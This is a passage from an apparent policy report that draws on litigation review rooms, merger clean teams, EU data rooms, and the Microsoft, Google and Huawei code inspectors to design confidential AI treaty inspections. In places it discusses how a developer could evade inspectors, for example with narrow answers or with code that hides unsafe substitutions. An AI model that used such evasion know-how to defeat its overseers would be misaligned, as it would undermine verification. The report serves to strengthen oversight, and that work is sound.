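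An inspector who visits several developers also gets better at the job. After seeing a trick at one company, the inspector will look for it at the next. A treaty body would want this, as long as the inspector didn't explain the search by describing the first company's methods to the second company's engineers. A literal ban on using knowledge from an earlier visit would make experienced inspectors unusable, much as Kleinfeld feared for competition lawyers. The rule should instead ban passing on a developer's methods or helping anyone build with them.

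### How Apple's licence terms reached Samsung

Lawyers have also leaked secrets by accident. When Apple and Samsung sued each other over smartphone patents in California, Apple had to produce its patent licences with Nokia and other companies. Only outside lawyers were allowed to see the terms. Samsung also negotiated licences with Nokia and could bargain better if it knew what Apple had paid.

An expert for Samsung used the terms in a report on damages. In March 2012, Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, prepared a copy for Samsung but failed to black out some of Apple's confidential information. The firm put the copy on a file-transfer site and emailed Samsung staff instructions for accessing it. It sent versions of the report several more times that year. More than fifty Samsung employees received the information, including senior people who negotiated licences.

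In June 2013, Samsung and Nokia met to negotiate a licence. According to a sworn statement by a Nokia executive, Samsung executive Seungho Ahn said he knew the terms of Nokia's deal with Apple, recited some of them, and remarked that "all information leaks". Nokia and Apple might never have found out that Samsung knew the terms if he hadn't said so. They went to the court, and Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal ordered Samsung to turn over emails and make witnesses available.

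In January 2014, Grewal found that Quinn Emanuel had broken the protective order by failing to protect the information, but that the evidence of deliberate misuse had shrunk to suppositions and inferences. He therefore refused to penalize the firm beyond making it pay Apple's and Nokia's legal costs in pursuing the matter, about $2 million. He considered that payment and the public finding of wrongdoing enough.

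The mistake happened when the law firm prepared a document for someone with less access. The rules for viewing secrets hadn't failed, since the people who read the licences were allowed to. An AI inspection would create many documents for people with less access, because inspectors would write one version of their findings for the treaty body, another for governments and perhaps a third for the public. A second person should check each version before it goes out. The developer could also review it, as Toyota did with the expert reports, to catch secrets that the inspectors missed.

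A much larger fine couldn't have made Samsung's negotiators forget the licence terms. Those terms lose value as contracts expire, but a rival developer that learned a better training method could start using it the same week.

### Proving a breach

To have someone held in civil contempt for breaching a US court order, the accuser must prove the violation by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than showing that it is likely. The accused can answer that they substantially complied with the order and made every reasonable effort to do so, or that they acted in good faith on a reasonable reading of it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California repeated the main parts of this test in 2025 and noted that judges can also impose a wide range of other sanctions on parties that disobey discovery orders.

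Such accusations often fail. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Order of Contempt* (2012) rejected one by XFMRS, which accused Halo Electronics of violating a protective order in a case that had already closed. Judges also limit compensation to the actual loss that the violation caused. In Dual-Deck, the defendants could point only to $10,000 in legal fees for the contempt motion itself, which the appeals court called a self-inflicted injury. An AI developer would struggle to put a figure on a training idea that may or may not have helped a rival.

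Few leaks of source code from review rooms are publicly documented. The best-known breach, Samsung's, involved contract terms in an expert's report rather than source code. The scarcity of known leaks may mean that the rooms work, at least against people copying whole files. Outside lawyers and experts also risk losing their reputations and licences if they leak code.

It reveals much less about ideas that people remember after they leave. A company that catches a reviewer reusing one may prefer to settle quietly, since a public fight would draw attention to the secret. Often the company would have nothing to detect, and an engineer who reuses an idea years later may believe it was their own.

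## Clean teams in mergers and the European Commission's data rooms

Apple's licence terms reached Samsung because a law firm sent out a report it had not fully redacted. Companies planning to merge also depend on redacted reports. They let a small "clean team" study both firms' confidential data, and everyone else in the two companies sees only the results that lawyers have approved.

### Why merging rivals need each other's secrets

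A company that wants to buy a competitor has to work out what the competitor is worth. That depends on which customers are profitable, what prices they pay and what the competitor spends on materials. If both firms are developing a similar drug, the buyer will also want to know whose version is further along, because it may not want to pay for both after the merger. Once the firms have signed a contract, they want to plan how to combine their factories and sales teams so that they don't waste the first few months.

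The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that review mergers, accepts that companies typically have a legitimate need for this information. But its staff warned in March 2018 guidance that the two firms remain independent businesses until the deal closes. Regulators can take months to review a large merger. During that time, a firm that knows when its rival will raise prices can raise its own with less fear of losing customers. If the deal falls through, as some do, the firm will still know its rival's plans.

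Merging firms that share secrets too early can break cartel law even if they never agree on a price. Competition depends on each firm setting its own policy without knowing exactly what the others will do. Under EU law, competitors can therefore break the law just by exchanging information, according to a document published by the OECD. In the US, an exchange often serves as evidence of a price-fixing agreement, but the FTC has also brought charges over exchanges themselves. While reviewing a merger between hair transplant companies, it discovered that the two chief executives had repeatedly told each other about price floors, discounts, future products and expansion plans. The FTC didn't challenge the merger but did bring a charge over the exchange.

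The firms can also get into trouble for gun-jumping, or unlawfully coordinating or sharing information before they may combine. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must report it to the government and wait while officials examine it. FTC staff say sharing secrets can contribute to a violation, but that violations typically also involve coordinating the two businesses. In a 2002 case against Computer Associates, for example, the merger agreement required the seller to get the buyer's approval before offering customers discounts of more than 20 percent.

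### How a clean team works

Lawyers for the two firms write a clean-team agreement before either side hands over its most sensitive files. They first decide who can join the team. Outside consultants, accountants and lawyers are the safest choice, since they don't run either business. Some teams also include retired employees, who know the industry but no longer make decisions in it, or current employees with no commercial role. FTC staff would exclude anyone responsible for competitive planning, pricing or strategy, much as judges exclude lawyers involved in competitive decision-making. FTC staff also want outside lawyers to vet every member, including people who join later.

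Then the firms set up separate storage, usually an online data room with a section that only the team can open. FTC staff recommend preventing people from downloading or emailing the confidential files. The firm that receives the data has to check that nobody has saved any of it on a drive that other employees can open. The firm that supplies the data can hide customers' names, or use an independent agent to collect and combine the figures. The supplying firm should also consider whether someone could piece together a secret from several documents that each look harmless.

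Team members may discuss the data with one another and with outside consultants, but not with their colleagues in the business. When they finish an analysis, they send it to antitrust lawyers, who remove anything that reveals too much. Jones Day's *FTC Warns Parties on Information Exchanges* (2018) recommends that the same lawyers also advise on which employees should join the team.

The executives who asked the question get only totals, averages or ranges, with no customer names. Hunton's *FTC Issues Advice Regarding Premerger Information Sharing* gives the example of showing a bid's final price without the price of each item.

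If the merger goes through, the firms become one company and no longer need to keep secrets from each other. If it fails, the clean team's members have to destroy the files. FTC staff suggest that bidders also destroy their own analyses of the data. This suggestion is stricter than the Northern California model order, which makes an exception for lawyers' archives.

Clean-team members still remember what they read after the documents are destroyed, so clean-team agreements often limit the jobs that employees on the team may take if the deal fails. For example, an engineer who has seen a rival's costs might have to stay out of pricing and sales for a year. This limit is harder to police than the two-year bar on patent work, because a company can't easily see who has joined its rival's pricing department.

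The right length for a ban also depends on the secret. A year is probably enough for most prices, which soon go out of date, but a research plan can stay valuable for much longer. A long ban limits an ambitious young manager far more than a retiree, which is a good reason to put retirees on the team. FTC staff don't mention later jobs in their guidance and recommend checking only that members don't hold a role in which they could misuse the information.

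### Two price lists and one savings estimate

Suppose two washing machine makers, Alder and Birch, want to merge. Alder makes 500,000 machines a year and Birch 300,000. Both buy the same three parts. Their executives want to know how much the merged company would save if it paid the lower of the two current prices for each part, so the clean team compares the two price lists.

| Part (one per machine) | Alder pays | Birch pays | Yearly saving at the lower price |
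|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | $40 | $44 | 300,000 × $4 = $1.2 million |
| Pump | $12 | $11 | 500,000 × $1 = $0.5 million |
| Control board | $30 | $27 | 500,000 × $3 = $1.5 million |
| All three | $82 | $82 | $3.2 million |

The team reports that the merger would save $3 million to $4 million a year on these parts. The executives can use that range to decide how much the merger is worth, but Alder's managers can't work out from it what Birch pays for any single part.

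Reporting the savings for each part would be much less safe, even though that column of the table contains only price differences. Alder's managers know they buy 500,000 control boards at $30 each. If they learned that the saving on control boards was $1.5 million, and knew roughly how many machines Birch makes, they could work out that Birch pays either $27 or $35. Someone who knows the control board market could probably guess which.

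Answers that are safe individually can also reveal a secret when combined. If the team had reported the exact total of $3.2 million, an Alder manager could later ask for the total without control boards. Subtracting the new answer, $1.7 million, from the first would reveal the saving on control boards. The lawyers therefore have to compare every report with all the earlier ones, and sometimes refuse a question they would have allowed if it had come first. An inspector who answers a long series of yes-or-no questions about a training run could reveal a secret in the same way.

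### The actuary who stepped aside

A supplier has good reason to dislike such a comparison, since the merged company will probably use it to demand lower prices. Omnicare, the largest American pharmacy company serving nursing homes, sued over something similar. The Seventh Circuit's *Omnicare, Inc. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2011) describes how two health insurers, UnitedHealth and PacifiCare, negotiated a merger in 2005. Both were then preparing to offer plans under Medicare Part D, a new government-subsidized drug program for older and disabled people, and both were negotiating prices with Omnicare.

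UnitedHealth agreed to pay Omnicare 12 percent below a standard list price, plus a fee for each prescription. PacifiCare broke off talks with Omnicare over price, but Omnicare later accepted PacifiCare's much less favorable standard contract without negotiating. Shortly after the two insurers merged, UnitedHealth abandoned its contract with Omnicare and switched to PacifiCare's. Omnicare alleged that the insurers had conspired to push down what it earned.

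The insurers had exchanged information. PacifiCare had told UnitedHealth that it expected to pay pharmacies 16 percent below the list price. For a drug with a list price of $100, PacifiCare would pay $84, while UnitedHealth had agreed to pay Omnicare $88. PacifiCare also revealed the average bids it planned to make for its drug plans.

The insurers handled their planned Part D bids carefully. In early July 2005, an actuary from a UnitedHealth affiliate met PacifiCare's representatives and learned PacifiCare's figures. He gave them UnitedHealth's figures in a sealed envelope addressed to a PacifiCare executive who wasn't at the meeting. He then wrote a summary of the financial risks in PacifiCare's plans and withdrew from further work on Part D. UnitedHealth's board approved the acquisition after a briefing on his summary.

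The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld a ruling that the insurers had won without a trial. The judges described the evidence as "generalized and averaged high-level pricing data, policed by outside counsel", according to Robins Kaplan, the law firm that had defended UnitedHealth. According to Clifford Chance's *Court of Appeals Releases Omnicare Decision Upholding Pretransaction Information Exchange* (2011), the judges worried that unreasonable limits on sharing would discourage mergers, but also that without any limits companies might use merger talks as a cover for price fixing.

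This was the first time a federal appeals court had examined information sharing before a merger, and the result is encouraging for companies that use clean teams. But Paul, Weiss' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal of “Buyers’ Cartel” Claim* (2011) warns that courts and both federal antitrust agencies may still examine what merging competitors share.

The actuary's withdrawal resembles the job limit in a clean-team agreement, but it took effect as soon as he had written his summary, before anyone knew whether the merger would succeed. That seems safer than starting the limit only when a deal fails, because a team member who returns to commercial work during the review could use the information immediately.

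### Altice's early start in Portugal

The telecoms company Altice took far less care when it bought PT Portugal, a Portuguese operator, from the Brazilian firm Oi. Altice signed the contract on December 9, 2014. The European Commission approved the deal on April 20, 2015, only after Altice promised to sell the two companies it already owned in Portugal, Cabovisão and ONI.

Altice got involved in PT Portugal's business before receiving approval. The contract gave it a veto over many of PT Portugal's decisions, including some on prices. An advisory committee of officials from 13 member states agreed with the European Commission that Altice had intervened improperly in seven cases. These included a mobile marketing campaign, several television contracts and the choice of a network equipment supplier.

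Meanwhile PT Portugal gave Altice commercial secrets. According to the law firm Noerr, these included costs and revenues by category, profit margins for different types of client, and future promotions. JD Supra also lists plans to expand the network. *Altice/PT Portugal* (2018), by the law firm Freshfields, describes the exchange as systematic, often initiated by Altice, and carried out without a clean team or other safeguard.

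According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Altice Group Lux Sàrl c. Commission européenne* (2023), the Commission learned of one meeting between the two companies' executives from press reports. It asked Altice for details a week before approving the merger and opened a formal investigation the following year.

In *Case M.7993* (2018), the European Commission fined Altice €62.25 million for putting a merger into effect before notifying the Commission, and another €62.25 million for doing so before getting its approval. In 2021 the EU's General Court cut the first fine by 10 percent, partly because Altice had told the Commission about the deal before signing. In 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reduced that fine again, to €52.9 million, and left the second unchanged, for a total of about €115 million.

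The lawyers Engel, Kuhn and Liu write in *Gun-Jumping in M&A* (2023) that the second cut came because the Commission hadn't justified equal fines for two infringements of different duration. They find fining a company twice for exactly the same conduct a bit like double jeopardy. They add that a buyer can break the rules by having the power to control the other firm, even if it never uses that power.

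The Commission treated the exchange of secrets as supporting evidence that Altice was already influencing PT Portugal, and the courts agreed that the Commission could do so. A clean team alone probably wouldn't have saved Altice, because the vetoes would still have been in the contract. The General Court didn't discuss the lack of a clean team, according to the National Law Review's *EU General Court Clarifies Rules on Gun Jumping*. The court objected that Altice didn't need the information to protect the value of the company it was buying.

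That objection would matter for a treaty too. A well-run clean team controls who sees a secret and what they report, but whoever asks for the secret still has to show why they need it.

### Three oil companies and a shared data room

In January 2025, the American oil companies XCL, Verdun and EP Energy agreed to pay a record penalty for gun-jumping. EP competed with XCL in Utah and with Verdun in Texas. XCL and Verdun had the same management. On July 26, 2021, Verdun agreed to buy EP for about $1.4 billion and pass its Utah business to XCL. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. XCL Resources Holdings, LLC* (2025) gives the government's account of the next 94 days. The companies settled without admitting the allegations.

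XCL stopped EP's work on new wells the day the companies signed the merger agreement. An EP executive emailed XCL that afternoon to confirm that EP should shut down "all currently planned fracs until after the close." (Fracs crack underground rock to release oil.) XCL let the work resume in mid-August, after the companies realized that the FTC would investigate the merger.

The contract also required EP to get approval for any operation costing more than $250,000, which is a low threshold in the oil business. In practice, EP asked permission for much smaller purchases, such as gauges. When the halt in drilling contributed to a shortage of oil that autumn, XCL covered EP's deliveries. EP's customers began to contact XCL directly, sometimes without including EP.

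EP gave its competitors XCL and Verdun nearly unlimited access to its secrets. Their staff, including both chief executives, received daily reports on how much oil EP produced and sold. They could also get EP's customer contracts, prices and plans for its drilling sites. According to the complaint, EP did not limit who saw this information or how they used it, and the buyers offered no protection either.

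EP had set up an online data room, supposedly so that the buyers could evaluate the deal. Two days after the signing, a Verdun employee who worked in sales and marketing used prices from it to suggest changes to what EP charged its customers. An EP employee consulted this person while negotiating with the customers and got Verdun's approval for the new contracts. Verdun also told EP to raise some prices that Verdun considered too low, and EP did. In a careful merger, the files would also be in one place, but sales and marketing staff could not open them.

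The companies changed the contract on October 27, 2021, so that EP could run its own business again. By then XCL had spent three months directing and studying EP's operations in Utah. The FTC was concerned about competition there, and the settlement of its merger review required the companies to sell those operations to another producer, Crescent Energy. Crescent therefore acquired wells that XCL's staff had learned a great deal about.

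The penalty under the Department of Justice's *[Proposed] Final Judgment* (2025) was $5,684,377. EP agreed to pay half, and XCL and Verdun were together responsible for the other half. The Department of Justice's *Oil Companies to Pay Record Civil Penalty* calls this the largest penalty for illegal coordination before a merger. A few months earlier, Legends Hospitality settled gun-jumping allegations for $3.5 million, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Gibson Dunn Discusses Record Gun Jumping Penalty Secured by FTC* (2025).

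Even the record amount is only about 0.4 percent of the purchase price. A buyer that expected to gain more than that from an early start might accept the risk. Making EP pay half was sensible, though, because it gives future sellers a reason to protect their secrets.

The judgment also sets conditions for sharing secrets about competing products in future deals. Antitrust lawyers must supervise the exchange, and the companies must sign an agreement that limits use of the information to evaluating the deal or planning the combination. Nobody directly responsible for marketing, pricing or selling a competing product may see the information, and the recipient must delete it if the deal fails. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Secures $5.68M HSR Gun-Jumping Penalty from 2021 Deal* describes these conditions as a requirement to use a clean-team agreement.

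These conditions don't limit which jobs people can take later. An employee in finance could read a rival's prices and move to sales soon after the merger collapsed. The use restriction would still apply, but the employee would have to ignore those prices every time a customer asked for a quote.

The enforcement terms are stricter. The judgment lasts ten years and requires yearly training, and many employees must confirm in writing that they know a violation could lead to a criminal conviction. Government representatives may inspect the companies' records and interview their staff. The companies also agreed that the government could prove contempt by showing that a violation more likely than not occurred, rather than by the usual standard of clear and convincing evidence. A treaty could also set this lower standard of proof in advance.

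In May 2025 the Justice Department asked the court to enter the judgment, according to the list of filings in *U.S. v. XCL Resources Holdings, LLC, et al* (Department of Justice, 2025). The FTC still listed the case as pending in December 2025.

### The Commission's data rooms

A company accused of breaking competition law may also need to see its rivals' secrets to defend itself. When the European Commission plans to block a merger or fine a company, it first sends a statement of objections, which sets out its case. The company has a right to answer the evidence against it, but some of that evidence may be confidential figures that the Commission collected from competitors and can't simply hand over.

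The European Commission sometimes sets up a data room for confidential material. Its 2015 paper on best practices explained how a company's outside lawyers and economists can study the material on offline computers in a room the Commission controls. The company can't send its own employees. The advisers write a report, and Commission officials check it for secrets before the company sees it. The Commission's *Data rooms and confidentiality rings* calls the data room an exceptional tool and limits access and use to what the company's defense strictly requires.

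Suppose the Commission objects to a merger of two supermarket chains because its economic model predicts that prices would rise by 6 percent. It built the model with sales data from four other chains. The merging companies' economists run the model again in the data room and find that the predicted increase falls to 1 percent if they leave out December, when people shop differently. The merging companies can learn this result and use it in their defense, but they cannot see the other chains' data, such as what each charged for milk.

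To find that, the economists had to run the model with different assumptions, just as Nathaniel Adams needed to run the DNA-matching program in New Jersey. A data room that only let them read a table of the Commission's results would have protected the chains equally well, but it would have made the visit almost useless.

A British court dealt with a similar problem in 2013, after outside advisers complained about the strict rules in a data room run by the Competition Commission, then one of the UK's competition authorities. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Competition Appeal Tribunal Rules That Use of Data Rooms Is Lawful* (2013) reports that the court accepted data rooms in principle but wanted better working conditions. The advisers had to be able to take full notes, even if the notes stayed in the room, and to test how robust the authority's economic model was. They also needed to discuss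 their response with people outside without revealing secrets, and to visit more than once, because a proper response takes more than one draft.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which later took over this work, has sometimes let the data leave its building. During an investigation of the energy market, it gave each company's advisers a hard drive with the confidential material, which they could load onto only a few standalone computers in their offices. Participants at a CMA discussion supported using this approach again, particularly where it avoided the need for a data room. It is more convenient, but the authority can no longer watch the computers, which may be an acceptable risk for energy prices but would not be for model weights.

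The CMA's *Draft confidentiality ring undertakings* allow the British authority to end the access of an adviser who breaks the rules, and also to refuse that person access to later data rooms, including those in other investigations. For a lawyer or economist who specializes in competition cases, this could be worse than a fine. The authority also doesn't need to calculate the harm the leak caused. A treaty body could use the same penalty against inspectors who want to keep working in the field, although it wouldn't deter someone who planned to leak a secret once and then leave the field.

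The EU also has a more flexible arrangement called a confidentiality ring, in which the parties negotiate who gets access. The companies that supplied the documents then don't have to prepare a redacted version of each one.

The 2015 rules are still a model for other countries. In February 2026, Moldova's competition authority compared its draft rules for data rooms with the Commission's (Consiliul Concurenței, 2026). The Commission's standard terms allow disclosure only to outside counsel and include a ready-made confidentiality agreement. Moldova is aligning its competition law with the EU's because it wants to join.

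The Commission's role creates a conflict of interest. Its officials check a report that may show their own case to be wrong, and they could be tempted to call an embarrassing finding confidential. A treaty body that had accused a developer of cheating would be in the same position. It would be better if someone who had no part in the accusation checked the report and had to give a written reason for every deletion.

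### An answer in place of the evidence

A reviewer in a patent suit leaves with some of the evidence, printed lines of code that the judge and the other side's expert can check. The clean team used secret data to give the washing-machine executives an estimate of $3 million to $4 million that they were free to use. The executives had no price lists to compare it with, so they had to trust that it was right.

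| | Patent review room | Clean team | Commission data room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the secrets | Outside lawyers and experts | Outsiders, retirees and staff with no commercial role | Outside lawyers and economists |
| Who runs the arrangement | The producing party or a neutral agent | The merging firms and their lawyers | The Commission |
| What the client gets | A report with the secrets blacked out | Totals, averages or ranges | A report that officials have checked |
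| Who can compare the answer with the secrets | The judge and the other side | Only the team and its lawyers until the merger closes | The Commission |

A range reveals much less than a page of code, but it can also hide more mistakes. Suppose the clean team had misread Birch's price for a box of ten pumps as the price of one. The lawyers who check the report for secrets might never notice. If the answer mattered enough, the firms could have two team members do the calculation separately and compare results before the report went out.

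The Commission's data room works better in this respect, because each side can check the other's work without the client seeing its rivals' figures. The officials already have those figures and have strong reason to look for mistakes in a report that attacks their case, just as the client's economists do with the Commission's model.

### When both sides want the deal

A clean team works partly because both firms want the merger. The seller wants the money, so it answers questions, explains confusing spreadsheets and fixes the data room when it breaks. If it is slow, the buyer may offer less or abandon the deal. OpenAI had no such reason to help the newspapers suing it, and an AI developer would probably see little benefit in a fast and thorough inspection.

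Merging firms can also agree on a useful question for the clean team. Alder and Birch both wanted to know how much they would save, so neither tried to steer it toward an irrelevant one. A developer that had broken a treaty would prefer a question it could answer truthfully without revealing the violation. The treaty body would therefore have to write the question itself, and would need people who understand AI training well enough to recognize what a narrow answer omits.

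Once the merger closes, the buyer owns the other firm's files and can compare the clean team's estimate with the real invoices. A seller that supplied false data therefore has to expect the buyer to find out and possibly sue. An inspector never takes over the AI developer, so a false answer could go undetected for years unless another inspection or a whistleblower exposed it.

But the wish to merge can also make firms careless with their secrets. EP sent daily reports to its competitors because it expected them to own the business soon, and PT Portugal shared its future promotions with Altice before the Commission had approved the merger. An AI developer would have no such reason to share secrets with a foreign inspector and would guard them closely, so the treaty's rules would have to focus more on making it disclose enough.

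The chains in the supermarket example didn't want the merger or a data room, and they might have preferred to keep their sales figures from everyone. The arrangement could still work because the Commission can demand information from companies and fine them if they refuse. It also stays in charge of the room, so the chains don't have to trust the merging companies' promises. An international inspectorate would need similar powers over developers, or the help of a national authority willing to use its own.

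## Standing inspectors of source code: Microsoft, Google and Huawei

A clean team or data room lasts only for one deal or case. Inspectors under a treaty would have to return whenever a developer trained an important new model, and they would need to know the developer's systems well enough to notice changes. US judges and the British government have set up inspectors of this kind, who examine the same company's code for years.

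### Three experts on Microsoft's campus

In 1998 the US government and a group of states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. The settlement restricted the company's conduct but didn't break it up. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) required Microsoft to offer the twenty largest computer makers uniform Windows licences, disclose the interfaces through which its own browser, media player and similar programs used Windows, and license the protocols that Windows computers use to communicate with its servers.

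A computer maker can easily check its licence, but an outsider can't easily tell whether Microsoft has disclosed every interface. If Microsoft's browser used an undocumented shortcut into Windows, rivals might notice only that their own browsers ran worse. Checking for this required comparing the source code with the published documents, so the judgment created a technical committee of three experts in software design and programming.

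The government side chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Either side could object to a choice only if the person failed the conditions on expertise and conflicts of interest. Members couldn't have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year, or served as a hired expert in the case. They also couldn't work for Microsoft or its competitors for two years after leaving, unless both sides agreed to an exception. This restriction is much broader than the two-year bar on patent work. A list of court papers in Microsoft's *U.S. Antitrust Case* shows that the government proposed Harry Saal and Franklin Fite in November 2002, and that Edward Stritter was nominated in January 2003.

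Microsoft had to give the committee a permanent office on its campus in Redmond, Washington. Members could interview staff, copy documents, and enter any building or use any system open to Microsoft personnel. They could "study, interrogate and interact with" the source code after signing Microsoft's standard confidentiality agreement for code, which the government side had to approve. The judgment set no limit on pages or visits, though the confidentiality agreement may have.

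The committee reported to the government side every six months, and immediately if it suspected a violation. It could share what it learned only with Microsoft, the government side and the court, and its members couldn't make public statements about their work. It also investigated complaints from other companies and could keep their names secret.

The judgment barred the use of the committee's findings in any enforcement proceeding and barred committee members from testifying. If they found a violation that Microsoft refused to fix, the government had to prove it with other evidence, which its representatives could collect under their separate right to inspect the code. The ban probably made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk, and it suited a committee that was supposed to settle complaints informally. A similar ban would be riskier under a treaty, because a developer could change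 its code while a second team gathered the evidence again.

The original term was five years. According to a U.S. Department of Justice filing, a 2006 agreement extended the rule on protocols and the committee's work to November 2009. The committee probably spent much of its later years checking whether Microsoft had described its protocols accurately. The court papers include a *Second Modified Final Judgment* (2009), and the case ended in May 2011, more than eight years after the committee started.

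### Google's committee is a year old

A federal judge in Washington, Amit Mehta, used a similar arrangement after finding that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief, in Google Search Antitrust* (2025). He instead imposed rules on its behavior, including a ban on exclusive contracts. Unlike a one-time sale, such rules require someone to check compliance for as long as they last.

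Mehta set a six-year term. Most of the rules would start 60 days after he entered the judgment, but those on a technical committee would start immediately, according to the decision text reproduced by Picker (2025), in *Antitrust*.

PYMNTS reported that members of Google's committee must not have worked for the company or its rivals within a set period, and that they can see its source code and algorithms under confidentiality rules. Google must also share some of its search data with certain competitors, but not its ranking models. The committee can examine secrets that the competitors won't receive, which should help it check whether Google is handing over the right data.

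The two sides disagreed about what the September decision meant and submitted competing drafts of the judgment, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). Mehta issued the final version on December 5, 2025, and discussed its terms in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion*.

Four months later, in *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust*, Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026) were still proposing how the committee should work. The contributors included employees of the search engine DuckDuckGo and the advertising company adMarketplace, which have a commercial interest in strict supervision of Google. As of December 2026, the judgment is only a year old, so it's too early to say whether this committee will work as well on paper secrets as on live systems that change every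 day.

### A Chinese company's code in an English town

Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, had supplied equipment to British phone companies for years before it let British-vetted engineers examine its code. In November 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre and employed its staff, but they needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, directed the technical work, later through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

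New recruits worked under escort until their clearance came through, which usually took about six months. In 2017 three failed to get clearance and had to leave, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018). When the centre moved to a new building in 2018, British security teams had to approve it as secure enough for the work, and Huawei's headquarters had to approve it as secure enough to hold all the company's source code.

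NCSC approved a yearly plan that aimed to cover every relevant product at least once every two years. From 2012 the centre sent its results to NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details while British networks protected themselves, as it did in 2019.

### Inspectors on the company's payroll

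In June 2013, the British parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee questioned whether a centre staffed by Huawei employees could be independent of Huawei. The committee wanted GCHQ to employ the staff or, failing that, stronger oversight and more government involvement in hiring.

The government chose the second option after a review by its National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) explains that Huawei had signed confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would make it harder to show their code to people outside the company. The government also worried that taxpayers could face liabilities if GCHQ stood between Huawei and its customers. An AI developer that licenses data or software from other companies could also raise the objection about confidentiality agreements.

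Before the review, GCHQ could block appointments only through security vetting. Afterwards, it led the selection of the centre's senior staff. An oversight board followed in 2014, with a senior GCHQ official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair. By 2019 it also included other Huawei managers, the head of the centre, several government officials, and representatives of BT and Vodafone. The board tried to reach consensus, but GCHQ had final authority over its decisions.

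The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year, at the government's expense and with security-cleared staff. It checked whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered through budgets, hiring, purchasing or planning, and repeatedly found no major concerns. The audit didn't cover the quality of the technical work, which GCHQ reviewed separately. It also didn't cover whether the arrangement was a good idea, or who had access to the building and its computers.

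The auditors found that in 2019 Huawei received three reports on low-impact flaws before the centre had formally sent them to NCSC or the phone companies, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*. The centre then changed its software to prevent this.

The head of the centre controlled its money and hiring under a letter of authority from Huawei. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that the letter expired on December 20, 2020, and that Huawei was late in issuing a new one. The board reported no harm from the delay, but the inspectors' independence shouldn't depend on a letter that the inspected company has to renew.

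### What the centre found

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British phone companies in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. NCSC attributed the increase to better work by the centre and to some especially badly written components. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019. They relied on tools that could scan a whole product, because Huawei's software was too large and complex to analyze otherwise.

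The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* says the engineers found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a free library of encryption software, in the software of a 4G base station. The copies came from four versions, and there were another 304 partial copies. A well-run company can fix a flaw in OpenSSL in one place, but Huawei would have had to find and fix every copy. A later release had only six full copies, but it still seemed to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

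Another discovery is more relevant to finding hidden behavior. Huawei's coding rules required functions that check whether data will fit before copying it into memory. In the base station's code, some lines made the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) replace a safe function with an unsafe one. A reviewer could read thousands of lines that seemed to follow the rules and miss the one line that made them unsafe. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice on purpose.

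The engineers also counted the unsafe functions in the finished program for one of the base station's circuit boards and found that about 11 percent of the direct calls to one common type of memory-copying function were unsafe. An inspector who could only read the source code, not build or test it, might have missed this.

British officials also checked Huawei's account of its procedures. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei described how it managed software components and showed some evidence that its staff followed the process. NCSC then chose OpenSSL as a test and had specific searches run on Huawei's live development database. The results showed that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of versions of OpenSSL, including unsupported ones with known flaws. Inspectors are much harder to mislead when they choose the example and see the live system than when they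 watch a presentation.

Huawei didn't always fix the problems well. After the centre found critical flaws in its fixed-line equipment in 2019, Huawei repaired them but added a command that could switch off other protections. NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects it knew about.

### Binary equivalence, step by step

The engineers in Banbury read source code, but for years nobody could show that the programs running on British networks were built from that code. Proving this match, known as binary equivalence, takes four steps.

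1. The company hands over the complete source code for one version of a product, together with the compiler, outside components, scripts and settings it used to build the program.
2. The inspectors build the program themselves.
3. They compare their version with the company's official release. The files don't have to be identical, because a build might, for example, record the time in the file. But the inspectors must be able to explain any differences.
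4. They check that the official release is the program the customer is running.

The centre first attempted this in 2011 and couldn't get past the first step. Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for the features that British phone companies had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it the next year, three months ahead of the deadline. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, so the centre's engineers had been working with incomplete code for roughly the first six years.

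Huawei and the centre next had trouble building the same program twice. They tried with four products and by early 2018 had succeeded with one. No British phone company could install that version because it depended on other software that their networks couldn't provide.

The cause was the way Huawei built its software. Its build machines still contained files from earlier jobs, and components that appeared to have the same version number had different contents. Some of its outdated tools could produce different results from the same source code, so a mismatch didn't necessarily mean Huawei had sent the wrong code. The centre had described many of these problems in a 2016 report, which Huawei rejected at the time.

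| Year | Product evaluations | Binary equivalence | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | One product | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | No more products confirmed | Limited assurance and no material progress |
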